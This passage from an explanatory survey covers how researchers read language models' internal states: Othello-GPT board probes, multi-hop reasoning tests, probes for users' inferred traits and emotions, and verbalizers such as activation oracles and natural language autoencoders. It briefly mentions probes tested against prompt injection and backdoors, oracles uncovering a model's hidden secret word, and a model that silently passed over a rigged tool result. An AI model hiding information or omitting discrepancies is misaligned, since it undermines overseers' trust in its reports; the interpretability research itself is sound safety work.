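In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know each disc's current colour, which may have changed many times since the disc was placed.

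In 2022, a different group, led by Kenneth Li, trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of Othello moves. It uses GPT-2's architecture and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), has 25 million parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that the model was never given the rules or the state of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves, and probes could read the whole board from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes a weakness in this first study: the probes were nonlinear and could have computed the board themselves.

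Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this worry in 2023. They found that a linear probe could read the board if the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". They could also edit the model's representation of the board along the probe's directions, with the same effect on the moves. The choice of labels matters because the players alternate. If the model marks a disc as "mine", the disc is black when black is to move and white when white is to move. To get the colour, a probe has to combine the disc's label with whose turn it is, in a way that no linear probe can.

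Another objection is that, even if these results are right, the model may have learned many local rules for computing the board rather than a general procedure for flipping whatever lies between two discs. Each rule would cover a few squares, such as "if this corner was just played and the next two squares are full, the second one is now mine". Such rules could work in common positions and fail in rare ones. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes many of the model's neurons with decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules.

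The edits answer part of this objection. Changing the board representation changes the predictions in the right way, which would not happen if local rules led straight from the list of moves to the predictions and the readable board were a by-product. Local rules can also coexist with a representation of the board. In the usual account, the model updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it, and either step could consist of local rules. The activations still contain the owner of each disc, which the text never gives, and this is enough to show that the model keeps implied information. The objection still stands as a doubt about how far that representation can be trusted in unusual positions.

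*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar board features, which the researchers could match to the real board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The finding is therefore not limited to one small model. It doesn't establish how the models compute the board, because different models could learn similar local rules from the same game.

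Othello-GPT also provides little evidence about storage. The model has to predict a legal move at every position, so it needs the current board at every position. It could update the board it computed one move earlier or recompute the board from the whole list of moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises earlier work that found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. A single attention layer can use only the embeddings of earlier moves, not a board computed at earlier positions, so a model this shallow must recompute the board each time. The representation gets stronger with more layers, and deeper models may reuse earlier results.

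### From templates to stories and Spanish

The beaker and Othello texts have a fixed format, which a probe could depend on. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether a probe trained on simple sentences also works on freer text. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

Each text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. For training, the researchers put random facts into templates, such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." For testing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the templates as short stories and then translate the stories into Spanish.

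The method uses separate linear probes for names, countries, foods, and so on, because a single probe for every possible combination of people and attributes would need far too many labels. Each probe compares the activation at a token, halfway through the layers, with one direction for each item in its category. It reports the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough. At "Laos", the country probe reports the country but not the person who lives there.

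To connect names with attributes, Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that activations also contain binding vectors, which work like tags. The activations at "Alice" and "Laos" share one tag, while those at "Bob" and "Peru" share another. The researchers found the part of the activation space that holds these tags and confirmed by interventions that the model uses it to match people with attributes. For every country, occupation or food, their method then picks the name with the most similar tag and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

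They scored the extracted list of propositions with the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions that the extracted and true lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. If five of the six extracted facts are correct and the sixth names the wrong person, the lists share five of seven distinct propositions, for a score of 0.71. On the stories and the Spanish translations, the probes scored within 10% of what the researchers got by questioning the model itself.

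The words "Laos" and "Peru" are in the text, so detecting the countries is close to repeating what the text says, perhaps even when it is in Spanish. The link between person and country is more interesting, because the embedding of "Laos" can't contain it. Still, the text states the link, or at least reports it as a story, and matching each attribute to the most recent name might often be enough to recover it. The study is better evidence for the sort of pointer described earlier, which lets the model look up who lives where when needed, than for conclusions the text leaves out. Feng and colleagues list changes of state as future work.

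They also tested the probes in three settings where the model answered wrongly because of instructions hidden in the text (a prompt injection), a trigger planted during training (a backdoor), or gender bias. In all three, the extracted propositions were more faithful to the text than the model's answers.

### The state that contains Dallas

The facts so far follow from events or statements in the text. Other facts follow only when the text is combined with facts stored in the model's weights. For example, a person would complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first recalling that Dallas is in Texas, which the prompt never names. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity and each of the two steps a hop. A correct answer doesn't show that the model took both hops, because Dallas and Austin often occur together in training data and the model may have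 learned to connect them directly.

To look for the bridge entity itself, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, collected 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder. They took the vector $x^l$ at the last word of the description, after layer $l$, and treated it as though it came from the last layer:

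$$\text{EntRec}^l = \log\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\right)_{\text{"Stevie"}}$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into scores for the vocabulary. The result is the log probability of the first token of the singer's name, a rough measure of how strongly the model recalls him at that point. They then changed the song to "Thriller" and checked whether the original prompt gave the higher value, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the best layer, it did so in 71% of cases for LLaMA-2 7B, 72% for 13B and 78% for 70B. To check that the title alone did not explain this, they also kept the title and changed the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The original prompt gave the higher value in 63%, 64% and 76% of these comparisons.

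For the second hop, they nudged the vector in the direction that most increased the model's recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model uses him to find his mother, its output should then be closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three model sizes, so larger models were better only at the first hop.

Both tests succeeded on the same prompt in up to 46% of cases, against a chance level of 25%. This adds little evidence for the complete path beyond the separate results, because two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed 45% of the time. Results varied widely between kinds of question. For questions about the national anthem of the country led by a given president, both tests succeeded in 66% to 82% of cases in every model.

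The model processes "The mother of" before "the singer of 'Superstition'", so it infers the bridge entity after the request has begun. The bridge entity in these tests is therefore not stored information in the strict sense.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, suggest that the second hop is weak because the model often identifies the bridge entity in a late layer, after the computation has passed the earlier layers that hold the knowledge it needs next. They tested this by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. This produced the correct answer for up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, which is an upper estimate of the effect because they counted a question if any combination of layers worked. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, in *Back Attention*, likewise traced many failures to a late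 stage, at which the model extracts the requested attribute. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models handle the hops one after another in successive layers.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features for Texas, the bridge entity, with those for California while the model processed a prompt about Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is the expected result if the model gets from Dallas to Austin in two hops, through Texas. A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain it.

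*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found something similar in Gemma 2 27B, with prompts that don't even describe the bridge. Each prompt pairs cities with their countries' capitals, such as "Lausanne, Bern", and the model has to continue the pattern for a new city. A few attention heads infer the country, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

### How far newer models get without writing anything down

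A model can pass a test of two-hop recall without two-step inference if the question's starting point and answer occurred together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore left out questions where this might have happened. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o invented facts, which no training text could have connected. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, so the failure may come more from how fine-tuning stores facts than from difficulty with two-step inference.

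*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions that combine real facts in unusual ways, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer without written reasoning, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. On two-hop questions like this one, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. With three hops, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and with four hops no model did much better than chance. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it, and he can't rule out that the model sometimes reasoned unseen.

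Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% on questions that asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, so recalling two facts is not the main difficulty in two-hop questions. The model can look up both numbers at the same time, but a two-hop question requires the result of the first lookup to begin the second. This fits Biran and colleagues' explanation, although adding numbers differs from naming elements in other ways.

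*Omanic* (2026) also found that the gap persists. When a model had correctly answered every step of a multi-hop question separately, its direct answer to the full question was still right only about 60% of the time.

Models answer multi-hop questions much better when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning switched off. From memory, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 misleading chains of facts, they scored at least 94% on questions with up to three hops. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models could reliably follow five or six hops in a lookup task.

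Not every transformer has this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The models read three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, the best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

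These accuracy figures don't show when a model connects the facts. If the prompt states that A leads to B and B leads to C, the model could connect A with C while reading the prompt or only after the question mentions A. One of Greenblatt's experiments suggests that at least some of the work on recalled facts happens after the question. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler between the question and the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions.

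The filler tokens can't send a late result back to an early layer, as Biran and colleagues did by copying it. Attention in any layer reads only what the layer below has computed, including at the filler tokens. If the model first identifies the bridge entity in layer 40, no position can use it before layer 41. The filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no more sequential steps, and it is still unexplained why this helps with questions that seem to need more steps.

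## Probes for the traits of a user who never names them

Users often don't say who they are, but their messages can contain clues. A user who writes "my daughter took her first steps today" is a parent and probably under 50. A dialect can suggest where someone comes from, and a question about homework suggests a child or a teenager. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that deleting the names of people and cities from messages does little to hide a city if a message mentions a landmark that identifies it.

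Some cues suggest a trait only through a stereotype. For example, if a user asks where to get beer, a model may treat the user as a man. This is an inference even if it is wrong, because the message doesn't state the user's gender and the link between beer and men comes from the model's weights. A probe can therefore correctly detect that the model represents the user as a man when the user is actually a woman.

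### A dashboard of what the chatbot assumes

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) established the approach used in this research, working with LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model now several generations old. Chen, Wu and colleagues found no suitable conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900. In each, the model played a user with a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

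They trained two sets of linear probes. For the reading probes, they added the start of a chatbot message after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and used the activations at the last token of the added text. For the control probes, which they intended to use for steering, they added nothing and used the activations at the last token of the user's message.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later trained a classifier on the same conversations with no language model at all. It used only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of characters, a word baseline of the kind described earlier. These are the shares of correct results:

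| Method | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe, sentence added | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe, nothing added | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Word and character counts | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Most common group | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The word counts did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes, even when taken only from the user's messages. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status, so the classifier was relying partly on how GPT-3.5 writes such users. The results for education also suggest this. GPT-4, used as a check, couldn't determine a user's education from the conversations unless the user stated it, yet word counts gave the right label 97% of the time.

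Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes didn't just pick up the text, because accuracy rose with layer depth. But the embedding of "is" is the same in every conversation, so it gives a probe no information about the user. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if attention only copied the user's words to that position. Garg concludes only that these accuracies can't establish whether the model represents its user.

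For their steering experiments, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice while the researchers pushed its activations towards opposite values of the trait, for example male and female. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its value, which a random guess would get right about half the time. It succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions when the directions came from the control probes, and on 80% to 93% when they came from the reading probes. In one case, the model had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it claimed that there were no direct flights. The model's answers clearly respond to these directions, but because the researchers supplied the trait, the experiment doesn't show that the model infers it from a conversation.

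They also built the probes into a dashboard and had 19 people use the chatbot. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, but always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have been right at least 82% of the time. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

The dashboard's errors are more informative. It labelled one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. Chen and colleagues observed several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. This would be expected if the probe measures the model's assumption about the user, although the same misleading words could also have affected the probe and the answers separately.

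### Stated traits against stereotypes

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, pointed out that users in the 2024 conversations revealed their traits mostly through stereotypes from the models that wrote the dialogue. The researchers therefore wrote the user's messages from templates to control what each user stated and what they only implied. Each user began with a plain greeting or one that stated a trait, such as "Hello, I am a woman". Over the next six rounds, the user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, and the model replied.

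| Introduction | Topics in the six rounds | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| States no trait | Neutral, such as bread | What the measures give without any cue |
| States no trait | Stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup | Whether the model infers a trait from stereotypes |
| States a trait | Neutral | Whether the model retains what the user stated |
| States a trait | Stereotypical of a different group | Whether stereotypes override the statement |

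The 404 stereotypical items came from 141 social science articles and an existing test of social bias. The 14,000 conversations covered 13 groups: four age groups, three genders, four races, and high and low socioeconomic status. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class, "no information", for the plain greetings. After the introduction, and again after one, three and six further rounds, they added the sentence "I think the gender of this user is", taken from the dashboard study, and read the activations after it. They removed the sentence each time before continuing the conversation. At the same points, they measured the surprisal of each group's name as a continuation of the sentence ($-\log p$ for a name with probability $p$) and recorded which group had the lowest. They also asked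 the model directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for instance by requesting books or films about people from the user's background.

The models mostly retained stated traits when the topics were neutral. After six rounds, the user's socioeconomic status still had the lowest surprisal in at least 99% of conversations with every model, and the user's age group in about 90%. Gender was the weakest, falling to 69% for Gemma. Probe accuracy varied more between models, staying above 90% on all four traits for Llama but falling to 67% on age for OLMo. Because the traits were stated in these conversations, the results measure memory rather than inference.

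When users never stated a trait but discussed topics stereotypically associated with it, the probe readings changed for many groups, especially in Gemma and Llama. The probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations after stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Both models also showed significant effects for teenagers, women, men and Hispanic users, among others. At most 2% of answers to direct questions named the stereotyped group, but some answers to indirect questions did change. For example, after Asian topics, Llama set a story about the user's own culture at a festival with Korean street food and K-pop.

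These probes are harder to dismiss as merely detecting words in the text than the dashboard's probes are. The introductions never mention miso soup, so a classifier trained on their word counts could not have learned to associate it with "Asian". That association must come from the language model, but it may be between words rather than a belief about the user. The model's own replies are part of the conversation, and a reply about miso soup may well mention Asian food. Attention could then carry "Asian" to the position where the probe reads. A useful control would be a user who wants to cook miso soup for a neighbour. If the probe still classifies that user as Asian, it is detecting the topic rather than the user's ethnicity.

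The neutral conversations also show that the probes are less accurate on text unlike their training data. The probes should have kept predicting "no information", and for OLMo they did. But for Gemma and Llama, their age predictions drifted towards "child", and for Gemma, their predictions of the other traits became more random as the conversation went on. The difference between stereotypical and neutral topics is therefore more reliable than any single prediction.

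Stereotypes had less effect when users had stated a trait, but they sometimes overrode the statement. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of conversations and the stated group in only 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama was resistant to stereotypes about most traits, but its probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also named the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

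To counter this, Neplenbroek and colleagues added the probe's weights for a chosen class to the activations in ten of the later layers. When they steered towards the stated group, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and the models mentioned it more often in their answers. If they steered too strongly, though, the answer contained only the group's name.

For users who had stated nothing about themselves, the researchers steered the model towards the probe's "no information" class. This mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before, possibly because the probe learned this class from plain greetings. Its direction may mark only the absence of a statement such as "I am a woman", so the model could still represent a guess about the user's gender.

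### When the probe's own sentence asks the question

The most likely word to follow "I think the gender of this user is" is a gender. To predict it, the model has to find or work out an answer at that position, whether or not it had inferred the user's gender earlier. A probe on the last token may therefore read an inference that the sentence itself prompted.

A reading taken after the sentence doesn't show what the activations at earlier tokens contained, even though the sentence can't change them. Surprisal has the same problem because it measures the model's response to the sentence. Indirect questions are less blunt, but a request for a story about the user's culture can also prompt the model to infer that culture. Every measure in *Reading Between the Prompts* therefore comes after text that prompts the model for the trait. The results show what the models can infer when prompted, and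 they are consistent with both a stored trait and one recomputed on demand.

A probe on the conversation alone, with no added question about the trait, would show whether the trait is readable before anyone asks for it. The dashboard study's control probes read the model's activations at the end of the user's message, and their directions steered the model better than the reading probes' directions did. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the control probes learned from activations for many different requests instead of the single task of naming a trait. But predictions from word counts were as accurate as the control probes, so the probes can't settle whether the model had inferred the trait.

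In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied activations from conversations on a larger scale, without adding a question at the end. They ran about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and took the activation $h$ at the last token. To get labels, they separately asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, including gender, income and trust in AI, and averaged the results over different orders of the options. The labels therefore reflect each model's beliefs when asked, rather than facts about the users.

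They then trained two matrices, $A$ and $B$. The first compresses $h$ into 128 numbers, and the second writes these into another copy of the model, which sees the question but not the conversation:

$$v = A h, \qquad \tilde{h}_{\text{question}} = h_{\text{question}} + B v$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$ to match the copy's answers as closely as possible to those of the model given both the conversation and the question. All the copy's information about the user must therefore come from an activation that the model computed before receiving the question.

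Holmov's group also tested whether probes trained on explicit cues work on natural conversations. They scored them by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, counts every group equally and is 1 for a perfect probe:

| Probe | Test data | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on explicit cues | Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Trained on explicit cues | Natural conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
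| Trained on natural conversations | Explicit cues | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Trained on natural conversations | Natural conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

A probe's near-perfect score on statements such as "I am a woman" therefore doesn't carry over to traits a conversation only suggests. This weakens the case for probes trained on introductions but doesn't refute the 2025 results. An added sentence might make stated and implied traits look more alike where the probe reads the model's state, since in both cases the model is about to name a group.

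Activations at the end of a natural conversation predict what the model will answer about its user, with scores of about 0.70. The activations could do this just by encoding the conversation's words. Holmov and colleagues' baseline can't rule this out, because it uses random vectors, which contain nothing about the conversation.

In Llama, steering through the compressed vector changed 78% of the answers about the chosen trait, compared with 21% for steering with the raw activations and 13% with random vectors. But it also changed 37% of the answers about other traits, so the directions for different traits aren't cleanly separate.

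The design also makes it hard to detect when a model hasn't inferred a trait. The questions on gender offer "male", "female" and "non-binary" but not "unknown". The probes read the average user vector as a male, European, middle-income user with no political leaning, but only the reading for harmless intent was confident. A forced choice could produce this default user even if the model hasn't inferred these traits. Verbalizers don't need a fixed list of answers.

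A probe at the last token may also miss a trait that is present at another token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how a model guesses a user's gender from a liking for the gym and heavy weights. The researchers started the model's reply with a Wikipedia-style infobox to make it name a gender, which gave them an answer to trace. They note that such inferences are hard to find because they have no fixed token position. If a probe fails at one token of a conversation without the added infobox, the trait could still be present at another, or the model could have kept only the words about the gym.

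### Emotions without emotion words

A user's feelings can also go unmentioned. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for them in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, without asking it what anyone felt. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. They then measured each emotion by how far an activation points along the resulting vector.

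Such stories are probably full of emotional words, so the vectors might detect words instead of situations. As a first check, the researchers wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, including one about a daughter's first steps for "happy". They read the activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The vectors generally responded to the right messages, but this check is fairly weak because several messages contain other emotional phrases, such as "I feel terrible" in the one for guilt.

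A better test changes a single digit. The user writes "I feel really great right now", reports having taken either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. Early layers show no clear difference between the two versions at the digit itself. In later layers, the reading for "terrified" is higher for the dangerous dose, both within the user's message and, most strongly, at the colon before the model's reply. The emotional words are cheerful and identical in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. The model must have combined the number with information about the drug learned in training.

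Another test describes a couple's marriage as going either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then continues with identical text about an anniversary party. Activations in later layers still differ over the identical text. This shows that context persists, but attention could have copied "hard" or "good" forward, so it is weaker evidence of inference than the change of dose.

The user says they feel great, so the "terrified" reading does not match their stated feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as an assessment of the situation. Readings at the colon relate more to the coming reply. In a test with eight other messages, they correlated with readings in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The vectors also affect the model's choices. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector to the descriptions of some activities, the model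 chose those activities more often, and when they added the "hostile" vector, it chose them less often.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing sign that the model represents a person's emotion continuously. They trained a classifier on conversations in which speakers expressed, hid or didn't mention their emotions. It chose from 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. It was right 76.0% of the time when speakers hid their emotions and 38.6% when they talked about something neutral. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, so the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data.

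They did find that an emotion can return when it becomes relevant. In 16 short texts, two people have different emotions, both named. When the text later refers to one of them, for example with "her", that person's emotion reappears in the later layers at that word. A lasting emotional state, if there is one, may therefore be nonlinear or exist only in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when relevant.

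## Translating activations into words

A verbalizer describes an activation in free text, so unlike a probe, it can mention something nobody thought to look for, such as a user's first language. But a verbalizer is usually a large language model itself and can make its own inferences. If it outputs "Jack now has the top", that inference may come from the model under study (the target) or from the verbalizer.

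### Patching an activation into a prompt

The simplest method is Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. A researcher runs the target on the story and saves the vector at "Jack" from one layer. The researcher then runs the copy on a different prompt, such as "This person owns a", and replaces one of the copy's vectors with the saved one. If the copy continues with "top", the saved vector presumably contained information about the top.

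The vector can go into any layer of the copy. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that the usual test tries every layer and counts the result as correct if any continuation contains the answer. This gives the method many chances to be right by luck.

Yang and colleagues looked for Stevie Wonder in a middle-layer vector by reading it as though it came from the last layer. This is a special case in which the copy does no further processing. Normally, the copy's remaining layers process the vector together with the new prompt, so the copy might compute who has the top even if the vector contains only "gave", "it" and "Jack".

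### Training a model to answer questions about activations

In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. They collected activations from conversations in which the target model had hidden instructions to behave in a certain way, such as like a pirate. From these activations and a question about the target's behaviour, the verbalizer learned to produce the answer that a model given the instructions would produce.

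Researchers at Anthropic extended this approach to what they call activation oracles. An oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the target model's activations to the oracle's own first-layer vectors at those tokens. They trained the oracles on Pan and colleagues' data and on seven sets of yes-or-no questions about texts. They also trained the oracles to predict, from a single activation, the words that came before or after it.

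One test used a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, even when asked directly. The Anthropic researchers took the activations at the "Assistant" token that precedes the model's reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" On this and three similar tasks, such as detecting that fine-tuning had made a model misaligned, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method in all but one case, where ordinary prompting could already get the model to reveal its secret.

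The secret word couldn't have come from the oracle's weights, because the researchers had trained the oracle on the original model, before fine-tuning added the word. If the conversation contained no earlier hints, the word couldn't have come from the text either, so the activations must have carried it.

But the secret word is in the target's weights and is the same in every conversation. The activations at "Assistant" can carry it because the model retrieves a learned fact there, just as it retrieved Sundar Pichai's employer at his name. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can choose a word during a conversation and keep it.

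The researchers also warn that an oracle may make an inference the target never made. The target's activations might encode several clues about a user without encoding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from could combine these clues itself and report that the user is Irish.

### What a verbalizer can answer from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested whether Patchscopes and LatentQA reveal anything about the target beyond its input. The standard test asks for facts such as the currency of a country. The target reads a text that names the United States, and the verbalizer has to answer "dollar" from the target's activations. As a baseline, the researchers gave the verbalizer's original model the text and the question but no activations. These are the average shares of correct answers over six kinds of fact:

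| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

On average, neither method did better with the activations than with the text. The verbalizers may still use more than the words, but a high score on this test isn't evidence that they do.

The researchers also checked whether a verbalizer could recover the words of a text from its activations. They trained another model on 8.8 million text passages to reconstruct a text from its activations in layer 15, and an ordinary Llama answered the questions from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token, Llama again averaged 0.64. When it used a single vector, the best version averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.10 for Patchscopes when also limited to one layer in each model.

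For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned targets on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fit the cultural associations of the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among people, and in the third both the people and the attributes were made up. They also varied whether the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts. These are the averages over the six attributes, with Llama as both target and verbalizer:

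| Facts | Target trained on them | Verbalizer trained on them | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | Yes | No | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | Yes | No | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made up, larger set of people | Yes | Yes | – | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Made up, larger set of people | No | Yes | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

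Verbalizers that had not learned the facts themselves did best when they could guess the answer from the name. When a target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers fit the original facts better than the shuffled ones. In the last two rows, the verbalizers were right about as often when the target had never learned the facts as when it had, so their answers must have come mostly from their own weights.

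The failure may be partly due to the activations, though. Even a linear probe, trained and tested on the larger set, was right only 18% to 38% of the time, depending on the attribute. If the target model had barely retrieved a person's favourite food at the positions and layers the researchers read, no verbalizer could have reported it. Each attribute in that set also had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

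The criticism also applies to activation oracles, since they are trained on the same LatentQA data and to reconstruct the surrounding text. But in the Taboo test, the target had information that the oracle lacked, as in the third row of the table, and the oracle still did well. This may be because the secret word was an ordinary one that the oracle had already learned and only had to recognise, while the made-up attributes were new to the verbalizers.

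### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA needs training examples with known answers, and its questions can suggest what to answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by training two models together, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with one activation in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the target model, reads only this description and predicts the original activation. Training minimises the average of $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction.

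The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from $\bar{h}$ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always predicting the average would give an FVE of 0.

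Both models start as copies of the target, and the verbalizer writes nonsense without initial training. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and describe what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions. The finished autoencoders, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

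The descriptions included user traits that the text only implied, such as gender or occupation. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only obvious clue in the message. After the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never another foreign language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

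In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before it called the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features of the activations contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The model apparently stored a result that the text hadn't stated and used it later, although the problem had given it a reason to calculate that result.

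### Suspicion of being tested

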